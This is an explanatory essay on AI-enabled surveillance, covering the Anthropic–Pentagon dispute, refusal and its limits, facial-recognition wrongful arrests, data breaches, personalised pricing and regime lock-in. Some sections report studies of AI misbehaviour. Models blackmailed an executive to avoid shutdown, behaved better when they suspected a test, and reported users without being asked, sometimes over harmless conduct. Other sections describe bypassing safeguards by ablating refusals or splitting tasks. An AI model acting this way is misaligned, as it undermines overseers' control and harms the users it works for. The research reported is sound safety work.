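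The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusing more dangerous. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too. Anthropic has survived so far. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, a day before Michael said on television that it was "definitely" a supply chain risk. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

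### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after Hegseth's post of 27 February. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. However, the extracts it published allowed the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and the limits on surveillance referred mainly to existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, pointed out that this gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid otherwise lawful uses.

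OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March after criticism from its own staff and others. Under the new wording, the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through personal data bought from companies. The restriction on purchased data goes beyond what the law clearly requires. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its models without a further agreement.

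The ban may be hard to enforce. The word "intentionally" may leave room for a search that targets a foreigner but also collects his correspondence with Americans. The clause also ties the ban to applicable law, so government lawyers could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. OpenAI has published only extracts, so outsiders can't easily tell who would win that argument.

OpenAI has some practical means of enforcement. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and that employees with security clearances would be involved. If those employees can see how officials use the models, OpenAI could learn of a breach that Anthropic would have missed. The employees would then have to report the breach within a classified programme, and OpenAI would have to risk the treatment that Anthropic received. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's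 safeguards "safety theater". He may have been biased, because OpenAI had just taken his customer, but the public can't check whether he was wrong.

Employees may be a separate check. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their own companies could gain from its exclusion. These employees have more influence than most objectors because companies need them to build models, at least until AI does more of that work.

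### Whether open models make refusal pointless

Patel doubts that any of this can hold for long. If the leading companies all refuse, he argues, the government can wait a year or so and use an open model that is less capable but good enough to take notes on a camera feed. The argument has four premises:

1. Open models will soon be good enough for mass surveillance.
2. The government can run them without the developer's permission.
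3. It can get everything else that it needs, such as data, chips and engineers.
4. Nothing important changes during the delay.

The first premise is already true of simple tasks. Patel's estimate of the cost of watching every American camera used the price of an open model. The premise is less certain for work that depends on long reasoning, where an agency using a weaker model would get more false matches and miss more people. Those errors would matter more to an agency looking for a few spies than to one trying to intimidate a large opposition.

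The evidence for the second premise is strong. Developers train open models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the model's files can undo that training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that in each of 13 open chat models, one pattern in the model's internal numbers largely determined whether it refused. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all of their other abilities.

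A single refusal by an AI model can achieve little. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The case concerns propaganda rather than surveillance, but a user who was refused help sorting through dissidents' messages could also go ahead without the model.

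Even without open models, companies' refusals can fail to keep a model from a government, because the government needs only one willing supplier. If six companies each had an 80% chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all six would refuse is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Their decisions won't be independent, since each has seen what happened to Anthropic. Once a good enough open model exists, the government can get a model even if every company refuses.

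Patel's third and fourth premises are weaker. An agency that runs its own model still needs data centres, access to cameras and people to connect them, and some of those suppliers could also refuse. Replacing a model can also be slow. After the talks collapsed, the military kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker, although it had strong reason to want a substitute.

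A delay of a year or two is worth something if legislators use it. They could also learn from Anthropic's refusal what to legislate about. Had the company quietly accepted "all lawful uses", few people outside the department would have known that surveillance of Americans had ever been in dispute. Patel himself praises the refusal for helping to establish a norm, and he wants laws that restrict how governments use AI for surveillance. His argument shows that refusal by suppliers can't be the permanent safeguard, but not that it is useless in the meantime.

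### Whether models refuse

A model could in principle refuse a surveillance request even if its supplier had not. Models turn down many openly harmful requests, but they seem less likely to do so than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues told people and language models to cheat on someone else's behalf, for example by misreporting income for tax. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Cheating in a tax game is very different from spying on a neighbour, but the experiment compares people and models on the same task.

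Surveillance is especially hard for a model to recognise because it consists mostly of innocent steps. A request to describe the people in a photograph could come from a blind user or from the secret police. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li got around models' safeguards by breaking re-identification into tasks that looked harmless, and linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications. When Staab and colleagues had models guess personal details from Reddit comments, Google's PaLM 2 refused about a tenth of the time and the other models hardly ever did.

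A human analyst who refuses an order remembers it and may warn her colleagues. A model usually doesn't remember earlier conversations, so an agency can reword a refused request and try again. If a model refused 90% of attempts at random, the agency would have a 96% chance of getting at least one answer in 30 attempts. It could then use the successful wording on millions of records.

Tests on public models may also provide little evidence about the versions that governments use. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it advertised that the models refused less when working with classified information. There are good reasons for this, since an intelligence analyst has to read about bombs. But outsiders can't test whether a government model would refuse to compile a list of the president's critics.

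The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage companies from training models to refuse such requests. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, under the majority's reading, ordinary model training and safety guardrails can count as "manipulation" if they risk disrupting a government function. A company that wanted to keep its military contracts might therefore train its models to obey.

### Models that report their users

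Some models have not only refused to help with apparent wrongdoing but also reported it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes a test in which the model worked for a drug company and could send email. It had been instructed to act boldly in the service of its values. When it found evidence that the company had falsified clinical trial data, it emailed regulators without asking anyone. Anthropic said that this required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools.

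Later research suggests that whether a model reports misconduct depends heavily on the setting. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao et al., 2025) tested whether models would contact outsiders when given staged evidence of misconduct. The reporting rate varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions nudged the model to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex or when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. A surveillance agency would probably give its models complex, well-defined tasks, and those conditions made reporting rarer.

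Models can also report people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, an auditing tool it released in October 2025, and found that some tried to blow the whistle in scenarios where the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

A model that reports wrongdoing could be a check on surveillance or a new form of it, depending on whom it reports to. If an agency's model alerted an independent inspector to an illegal search, it would do what whistleblowers do now. But a chatbot that told the police what its users confided would be informing on them. The Stasi had to recruit its informers, whereas a government that could dictate how one popular model was trained could inform on that model's users without recruiting anyone.

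A thousand copies of a model are also a poor substitute for a thousand analysts with different consciences. The copies have the same training, so if it taught them to overlook an abuse, they will probably all overlook it. They could also all make the opposite error and report the same innocent behaviour.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

A model that reads private messages could use them for its own ends. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in a fictional company:

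1. The model handled the company's email, with instructions to promote American competitiveness.
2. From the messages, it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon.
3. Other messages revealed that Johnson was having an affair.
4. The model could then send emails without anyone's approval.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nobody had told them to use the affair. Adding an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with other prohibitions, made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it.

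The situation was highly artificial. The researchers put the threat and the secret side by side in a small set of messages, whereas a real mailbox contains thousands of routine emails. They also left the model few other ways to protect its goal, while a real employee could complain to a manager. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some models may also have suspected a test, although this doesn't obviously explain the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

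The rates therefore don't measure how often a model in an office would blackmail people, but they do show that models could find a secret, recognize that it gave them power over someone and write a competent threat. A human blackmailer would want these skills from a model. Johnson also had no idea what the model had read, which is the usual disadvantage of people under surveillance.

Newer models do much better on the test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in it. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge, because the scenario is now famous and newer models are better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects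 that someone is watching may behave differently when it thinks no one is.

### What AI companies know about their users

AI companies also watch people. Their users ask about symptoms, marriages, debts and crimes, often in more detail than they would give a friend. When someone looks up divorce lawyers, a search engine records the search, but a chatbot may also record the person's reasons for it.

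How long companies keep these conversations depends on the product and the user's settings. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. Under consumer terms it changed in 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. Otherwise, it keeps them for about 30 days after deletion. It may keep conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them for breaking its rules. Some business customers can arrange for a company to store nothing.

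A court can override these promises. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI's obligation to save newly deleted chats ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. This may protect users less than the court assumed, since AI can identify some people from interviews even after such details are removed.

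Companies use software to scan conversations for signs of misuse, and employees read some of the conversations it flags. Anthropic could monitor the Pentagon far less closely than it can monitor an ordinary customer, though there are sound security reasons for the difference. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software couldn't intervene. On its public service, the company can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it.

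OpenAI said in August 2025 that if its systems detect that someone may be planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town. OpenAI then contacted the police, and it later loosened its criteria for referrals.

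The need to report a user is clearer after an attack than before it. If a company lowered its threshold for reporting, it would also give the police the names of many people who are writing thrillers or venting. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and that software detects 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of the rest. It would flag about 8,000 innocent people, or about 89 for every attacker it detected. Reviewers could clear most of them, but only by reading their conversations. Users who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some whom it might have talked out of violence.

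The police can ask for conversations as well. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information about 132 accounts in response. In 2025 *Forbes* found what appeared to be the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. Investigators in a child abuse case had learned two of the prompts from the suspect, who told an undercover agent about them. These numbers are very small compared with the number of users, and a judge must approve a warrant before the police can serve it on the company.

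Companies might give in to stronger pressure to hand over more user data. Patel writes that an American president can put pressure on an AI company without a court order, for example through permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust cases and contracts with the company's business partners. Anthropic fought a demand about what the government could do with its model, but that demand was public. Outsiders would be less likely to notice a private request for users' conversations, and the users might never learn of it.

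## Harm from errors, stolen data and commercial use

A secret request for chatbot users' conversations would involve both information asymmetry and oversight failure, but other harms from surveillance seem possible without either. Police can arrest the wrong person in good faith, hackers can steal data that an honest agency collected lawfully, and companies can use what they know about customers and staff to charge or pay them differently.

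One way to test whether such a harm is independent of both is to imagine that the victim could see everything the watcher knew and did, and that an outside auditor with the power to stop the watcher examined all of it. If the harm would still occur, it has a separate cause, but if it would start and then end within hours, only its start is independent.

### How a resemblance becomes an arrest

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a railway platform near St Louis. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a detective, after months without a suspect, uploaded a still from a blurry video to software that searches more than 250,000 police photographs. The attacker in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned photographs of several people who looked like him, and the detective built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a father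 of four with no apparent link to the scene.

Officers then showed the guard six photographs. He had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, but switched to Gatlin after an officer urged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps. This identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

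When facial recognition software picks the wrong person, a photo line-up used as a second check tends to repeat the mistake. The software has picked someone who resembles the culprit, and police fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble that suspect, so the witness naturally chooses the face most like the culprit's. According to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, tainted line-ups led to at least seven wrongful arrests. An officer who compares the two faces is prone to the same mistake.

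Investigators also trust the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2012 experiment cited by The Washington Post, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had put the print at the top of its list. Scores that look like probabilities make this worse. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes a police report that gave 93% confidence that Robert Dillon had tried to abduct a child in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles from his home. Such a score measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person, which also depends on how many other people's pictures the software searched.

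According to Dillon's lawsuit, the picture was a photo an officer took of a screen with a phone, and police never requested the payment records for food the suspect had ordered ahead. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the sheriff's office that provided the search blames "a people problem".

The Washington Post found usable records for 23 American police departments, and 15 of them had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence. The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests, and in six of them police hadn't checked alibis, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025). By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80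 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The true number is probably higher, but nobody can calculate an error rate because most departments don't say how often they search.

More accurate software wouldn't have prevented all of these arrests. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami after software correctly identified him in a bank's footage. He was cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket manager whom software correctly identified from photographs. Someone else had copied them from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. The manager spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees.

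### Why errors fall more heavily on some groups

Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's count are Black. Eight people are too few to establish a rate, but laboratory tests show that some software makes more false matches for some groups. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025), British government scientists tested the algorithm that searches the UK's Police National Database. They used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 police pictures, and compared results at different similarity thresholds.

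| Group | False positives at threshold 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0 | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0 | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0 | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The figure for Black women is based on only 60 women, so a few unusual faces could have changed it a lot. But the real database holds about 19 million pictures, and a larger gallery generally produces more false positives at the same threshold.

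NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positive rates in face recognition vary between demographic groups even with pristine photographs, because an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to faces from one group. This can happen when its training data contained too few faces from that group.

Newer software can narrow the gap between groups, though the size of the gap depends partly on the threshold chosen. The British police algorithm dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant group differences. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found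 no significant differences at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, but found them at 50 and below.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and raised the threshold for a possible match, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At the 25,000 or so searches a month given in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), this would mean a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500.

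In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the correct matches. If police used a similar threshold, either most of the leads they lost were false, or pictures from the street are so poor that even correct matches score low. The police case for the lower threshold is much stronger if poor pictures are the reason, but no one has published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

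### Whether error is independent

Error is arguably a separate pathway to harm. Some people look alike no matter how well a system is audited, and a search for one culprit among millions of faces will turn up innocent people. Even an honest officer with a fair-minded supervisor can arrest the wrong person, and the arrest does harm before anyone has checked an alibi.

People wrongly identified by facial recognition have been held for minutes, hours or months. Shaun Thompson, whom London police cameras misidentified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Alvi Choudhury spent close to ten hours in custody over a burglary in a city he had never visited. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail, accused of selling a stolen car in Florida, although time cards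 showed he was at work in North Carolina. A false match alone can lead to a half-hour detention, but holding someone for months takes further failures by police, prosecutors or judges.

The people who could correct an error often don't know that software was involved. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* says that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about it. In Florence, Kentucky, a detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested over a bad cheque, and his sworn complaint said only that he had found the man's photograph using "investigative tools", according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. Osorio had been working in Nebraska that day. Police chiefs may not know either. In Fargo, North Dakota, Angela Lipps had spent more than five months in custody before the chief learned that a neighbouring department's software had identified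 her (MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026)). The chief maintains that police had other evidence against her, and prosecutors could still refile the charges.

British ministers knew of bias in the facial recognition algorithm in October 2024, but the data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it until late November 2025. A year later the police inspectorate found that officers didn't always corroborate matches, and that about a third either wrongly believed that a match counts as identification evidence or were unsure (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*).

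Courts may now shorten some of these cases. On 6 November 2026, Judge Chad Meredith let Osorio's wrongful-arrest lawsuit proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

The worst harm an error can cause depends on what the watcher does with a match. If the Israeli officers' figures for Lavender are right, its list contained some 3,700 mistaken targets for bombing. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better guide to the possible scale in civilian life. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared welfare claims with averaged tax data, without any advanced AI, and unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. They could see the demands, and many knew that the sums were wrong. Oversight failed when officials disregarded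 warnings that the scheme was unlawful and let it continue.

### A wiretap system in someone else's hands

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had reached the systems some companies use for this. The American government says the hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, work for China. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American phone companies as victims. In August 2025 the FBI put the total at at least 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries.

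The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. The call records reportedly covered more than a million people, many of them around Washington. The wiretap information may have been the most useful, because a foreign intelligence service can learn from a list of the numbers the FBI is tapping which of its spies the FBI has found.

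Surveillance data is useful to anyone who obtains it, so the good intentions of the agency that collected it don't protect people once someone else has a copy. The agency has already recorded events, identified the people involved and linked the records. A thief only has to search them for secrets, and AI has made that search much easier.

According to a 2025 audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general, a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel identified an FBI official in Mexico City in 2018 and obtained the official's call and location data. The hacker also used the city's camera system, which the city had installed to fight crime, to follow the official and identify the people he or she met. The cartel used the information to intimidate potential witnesses and in some cases to kill them.

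Surveillance footage can be exposed without anyone breaking in. In December 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can zoom in on people and follow them, were open to the internet. Anyone who found the address could watch live, download 30 days of footage and change the settings without a password. A reporter stood in front of one camera and watched himself on his phone. Flock called it a limited misconfiguration and said it had fixed the problem. Flock also runs the separate licence-plate cameras that officers have misused to track people.

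The Condor cameras fail the independence test because researchers found them with a search engine for connected devices, so a competent auditor would have found them too. Salt Typhoon is a much better candidate because judges had approved the wiretaps and the system worked as Congress intended. Even a well-audited network can have a flaw that its owner doesn't know about. If careful security kept the chance of a serious breach to 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would still be 33%.

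Oversight also failed around Salt Typhoon. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law requires phone companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November in a two-to-one vote. The Department of Homeland Security also dismissed the members of a review board that was investigating the intrusion. Better rules would have made theft less likely but not impossible, so theft seems to have the most independent origin of these pathways. Much of the later harm still depends on information asymmetry, because people usually don't know that the thief has read their secrets.

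In the worst plausible case, a foreign government would use AI to search stolen records for secrets it could use to pressure legislators, judges and officers, and it wouldn't need many of them to give in. Keeping less data limits this damage even when security fails. A system that keeps records for 15 years, as ICE does with face scans, exposes about 180 times as many in a single break-in as one that deletes them after 30 days.

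### Prices set from personal data

A shop that charges everyone the same price loses customers who can't afford it and earns less than it could from those who would pay more. Personal data can help it estimate the most each customer would pay. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings from documents it had demanded from firms that advise on prices, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The firms it examined had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. For example, a shop could show more expensive baby thermometers first to someone it had profiled as a new parent.

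That example was hypothetical, because the FTC had to protect the firms' confidential information. The findings therefore show what the tools can do, but not how often shops use them to charge people different prices. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing at such an early stage.

A test of the grocery service Instacart came closer to measuring actual prices. In late 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. A shopper who saw only their own prices could not have noticed the differences, which the organisers estimated could cost a household about $1,200 a year. Instacart said it had varied prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and it ended its price tests within weeks.

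Personalised prices don't harm everyone. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested them on business customers of a recruitment website (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2023). Profits were 19% higher than with the most profitable single price. Customers as a group were worse off, but more than 60% of them paid less. The harm is greatest where people have few alternatives, as with medicine or the only supermarket in town.

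Personalised pricing relies on information asymmetry, because the seller learns how much a customer would pay while the customer can't see what others pay. To reduce the customer's disadvantage, New York has required sellers since November 2025 to disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. The notice doesn't show whether the price is higher or lower than anyone else's, so it gives customers little more than a reason to shop around. Maryland went further for groceries in 2026 and banned the use of personal data to charge a shopper more.

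The best argument for independence is that an informed customer may have no other seller to buy from. Someone who urgently needs a drug will still pay a pharmacy that she knows is charging her extra because of that need. An overseer with the power to ban the practice could protect her, and Maryland's law would give people that protection when they buy food.

### Monitoring at work

Employers increasingly log keystrokes, record calls and time each task. There is only weak evidence for the main justification, that people work harder when observed. In a 2022 review, Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples of workers and found essentially no relationship between electronic monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly less satisfied (−0.10). These average effects are small, but they vary widely between jobs.

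Monitoring can be useful when it targets a specific problem. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag probable theft by waiters. Theft fell, and weekly revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the drop in theft could explain. The waiters had apparently started putting more effort into sales.

An employer that records every task can also use the records to set pay. Binns and colleagues at Oxford examined 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). After Uber began to vary fares and pay by algorithm, its median share of each fare rose from 25% to 29%, and the drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation, fell. Uber disputed the figures, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a growing number of drivers. The drivers could take part, and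 learn what Uber kept on average, only because data protection law entitled them to copies of their records.

Hidden pay rules therefore depend heavily on asymmetry, but stress from monitoring doesn't seem to. In another 2022 review, Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples and found that monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, although workers had better attitudes towards it when employers were open and less intrusive. A warehouse worker may know exactly what her wrist scanner records, and an inspector may have confirmed that it is lawful, but she still has to keep up with it for ten hours. Changing jobs won't help if every warehouse nearby uses the same scanner.

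## Whether surveillance could make a regime permanent

Some writers on AI fear that surveillance could help lock in a political order, perhaps across the whole world, making it so stable that its subjects could no longer change it. A warehouse worker who can't escape her scanner by changing jobs can still vote for a party that would restrict it, but under lock-in she would lose that remedy.

### Lock-in, long rule and harsh rule

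A political order can last a long time without being locked in. Switzerland has had a federal constitution since 1848, but its voters often amend it. Harsh rule can also be brief. The Khmer Rouge killed more than a million and a half Cambodians but held power for less than four years before a Vietnamese invasion drove them out. Conversely, a mild government could be locked in, and its subjects would have no remedy if it later turned cruel.

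In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and that only military defeat removed the Nazis. If so, Germans could not remove the regime themselves, even though it lasted only twelve years. Caplan may overstate the lack of opposition, since German officers came close to killing Hitler with a bomb in July 1944. But subjects can clearly lose the power to change a regime that foreigners could still destroy, so a permanent regime would have to be safe from both.

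Lock-in also depends on a regime's prospects, which its age reveals only roughly. If a regime has a chance *r* of falling each year, its chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵀ.

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. A regime with a 1% risk of falling each year would have a 46% chance of lasting 78 years, but almost no chance of lasting a thousand. The family's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that its rule is permanent. A regime would need an annual risk below 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

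Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar distinction between degrees of harm in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They class AI surveillance that keeps hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control as a catastrophe from which humanity could eventually recover. They place a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove in their highest category, existential risk, alongside human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also treats a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential even if everyone survived.

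### The argument for permanence

The case that AI could make a regime permanent has four premises:

1. Autocracies end through revolt, coups, defection by the elite, failed successions or outside pressure.
2. AI surveillance can expose rebels, plotters and disloyal successors before they act.
3. AI can do the work of soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse orders.
4. No outside rival remains both able and willing to intervene.
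5. Therefore, nothing is left that could end the regime.

Caplan's list of ways a ruling group can lose power comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: foreign conquest, a mass revolt, a discontented middle group, or its own loss of confidence. He argues that seeing richer and happier people in freer countries weakened Soviet and Chinese officials' faith in their own system. A totalitarian state could shut out such comparisons, but it would then fall behind countries that kept learning from each other. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem, because it would have no outside rivals.

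The premises about surveillance and labour come from more recent work on AI. Amodei expects powerful AI to detect disloyalty as it forms. He also points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse to be cruel enough.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime's goals could long outlast its founders with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. An AGI system could store an exact description of the goals, keep copies in many places and check its later decisions against that description. Human successors forget, reinterpret and change their minds, but errors in one digital copy can be corrected using the others. The paper concludes that it would be technically possible for institutions built this way to pursue the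 same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if no outside force intervened. It does not predict that anyone will build them.

### How autocrats have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. These figures exclude leaders who died naturally or left office under their own regime's rules.

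Suppose a ruling group has a 5% chance of losing power each year, split among these causes in the same proportions. The table shows what would happen if surveillance eliminated some causes and left the others unchanged.

| Causes eliminated | Annual risk | Average time in power | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| Uprisings and public pressure | 4.0% | 25 years | 2% |
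| Coups | 1.6% | 62 years | 20% |
| Coups, uprisings and public pressure | 0.6% | 168 years | 55% |
| Everything except foreign intervention | 0.3% | 379 years | 77% |

By this calculation, a ruler who wants to stay in power should worry much more about his colleagues than about popular uprisings. The argument also depends heavily on removing outside rivals, because even if foreign intervention were the only remaining danger, the group would have only about a 7% chance of lasting a thousand years.

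However, the causes are connected. In Egypt in 2011, the army pushed out President Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of mass protest. Surveillance that prevented the protests might also have prevented the army's move, so the table understates how much protests matter.

A regime may also survive the fall of its leader. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes and distinguished three outcomes when a leader loses power: someone from the same ruling group takes over, a different group sets up a new autocracy, or elected leaders replace the old ones. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

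A country could therefore remain under autocracy through a long series of coups. If each change of regime has a 50% chance of producing another autocracy, the chance that five in a row will do so is about 3%. If better surveillance of the public raised the chance for each change to 95%, perhaps by stopping democratic movements from organising, the chance of five in a row would be about 77%. Surveillance of the public may therefore matter as much as surveillance of elites for keeping a country autocratic, even though surveillance of elites does more to keep a particular group in power.

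### Watching the people at the top

The base-rate problem is much less severe when a regime monitors only its elites. Suppose 15 of a regime's 300 senior officials are plotting against it, and software detects 80% of plotters but wrongly flags 10% of loyal officials. It would flag 12 plotters and about 29 loyal officials, so about 30% of its flags would be right. That is far better than the 1% achieved by a much more accurate system that searches a whole country for terrorists. A ruler could dismiss or transfer all 41 people, although this would give the 29 loyal officials a reason to hate him.

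Caplan nevertheless thinks that better surveillance is unlikely to make totalitarian regimes last longer. He argues that their leaders already had little to fear from the public, and that after Stalin the Soviet state could keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the real danger came from "closet sceptics" within the party. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the ranks to become Soviet leader in 1985, and his moderate reforms then got out of control. A camera in his office would not have exposed him as a sceptic, because it would have shown only a diligent official.

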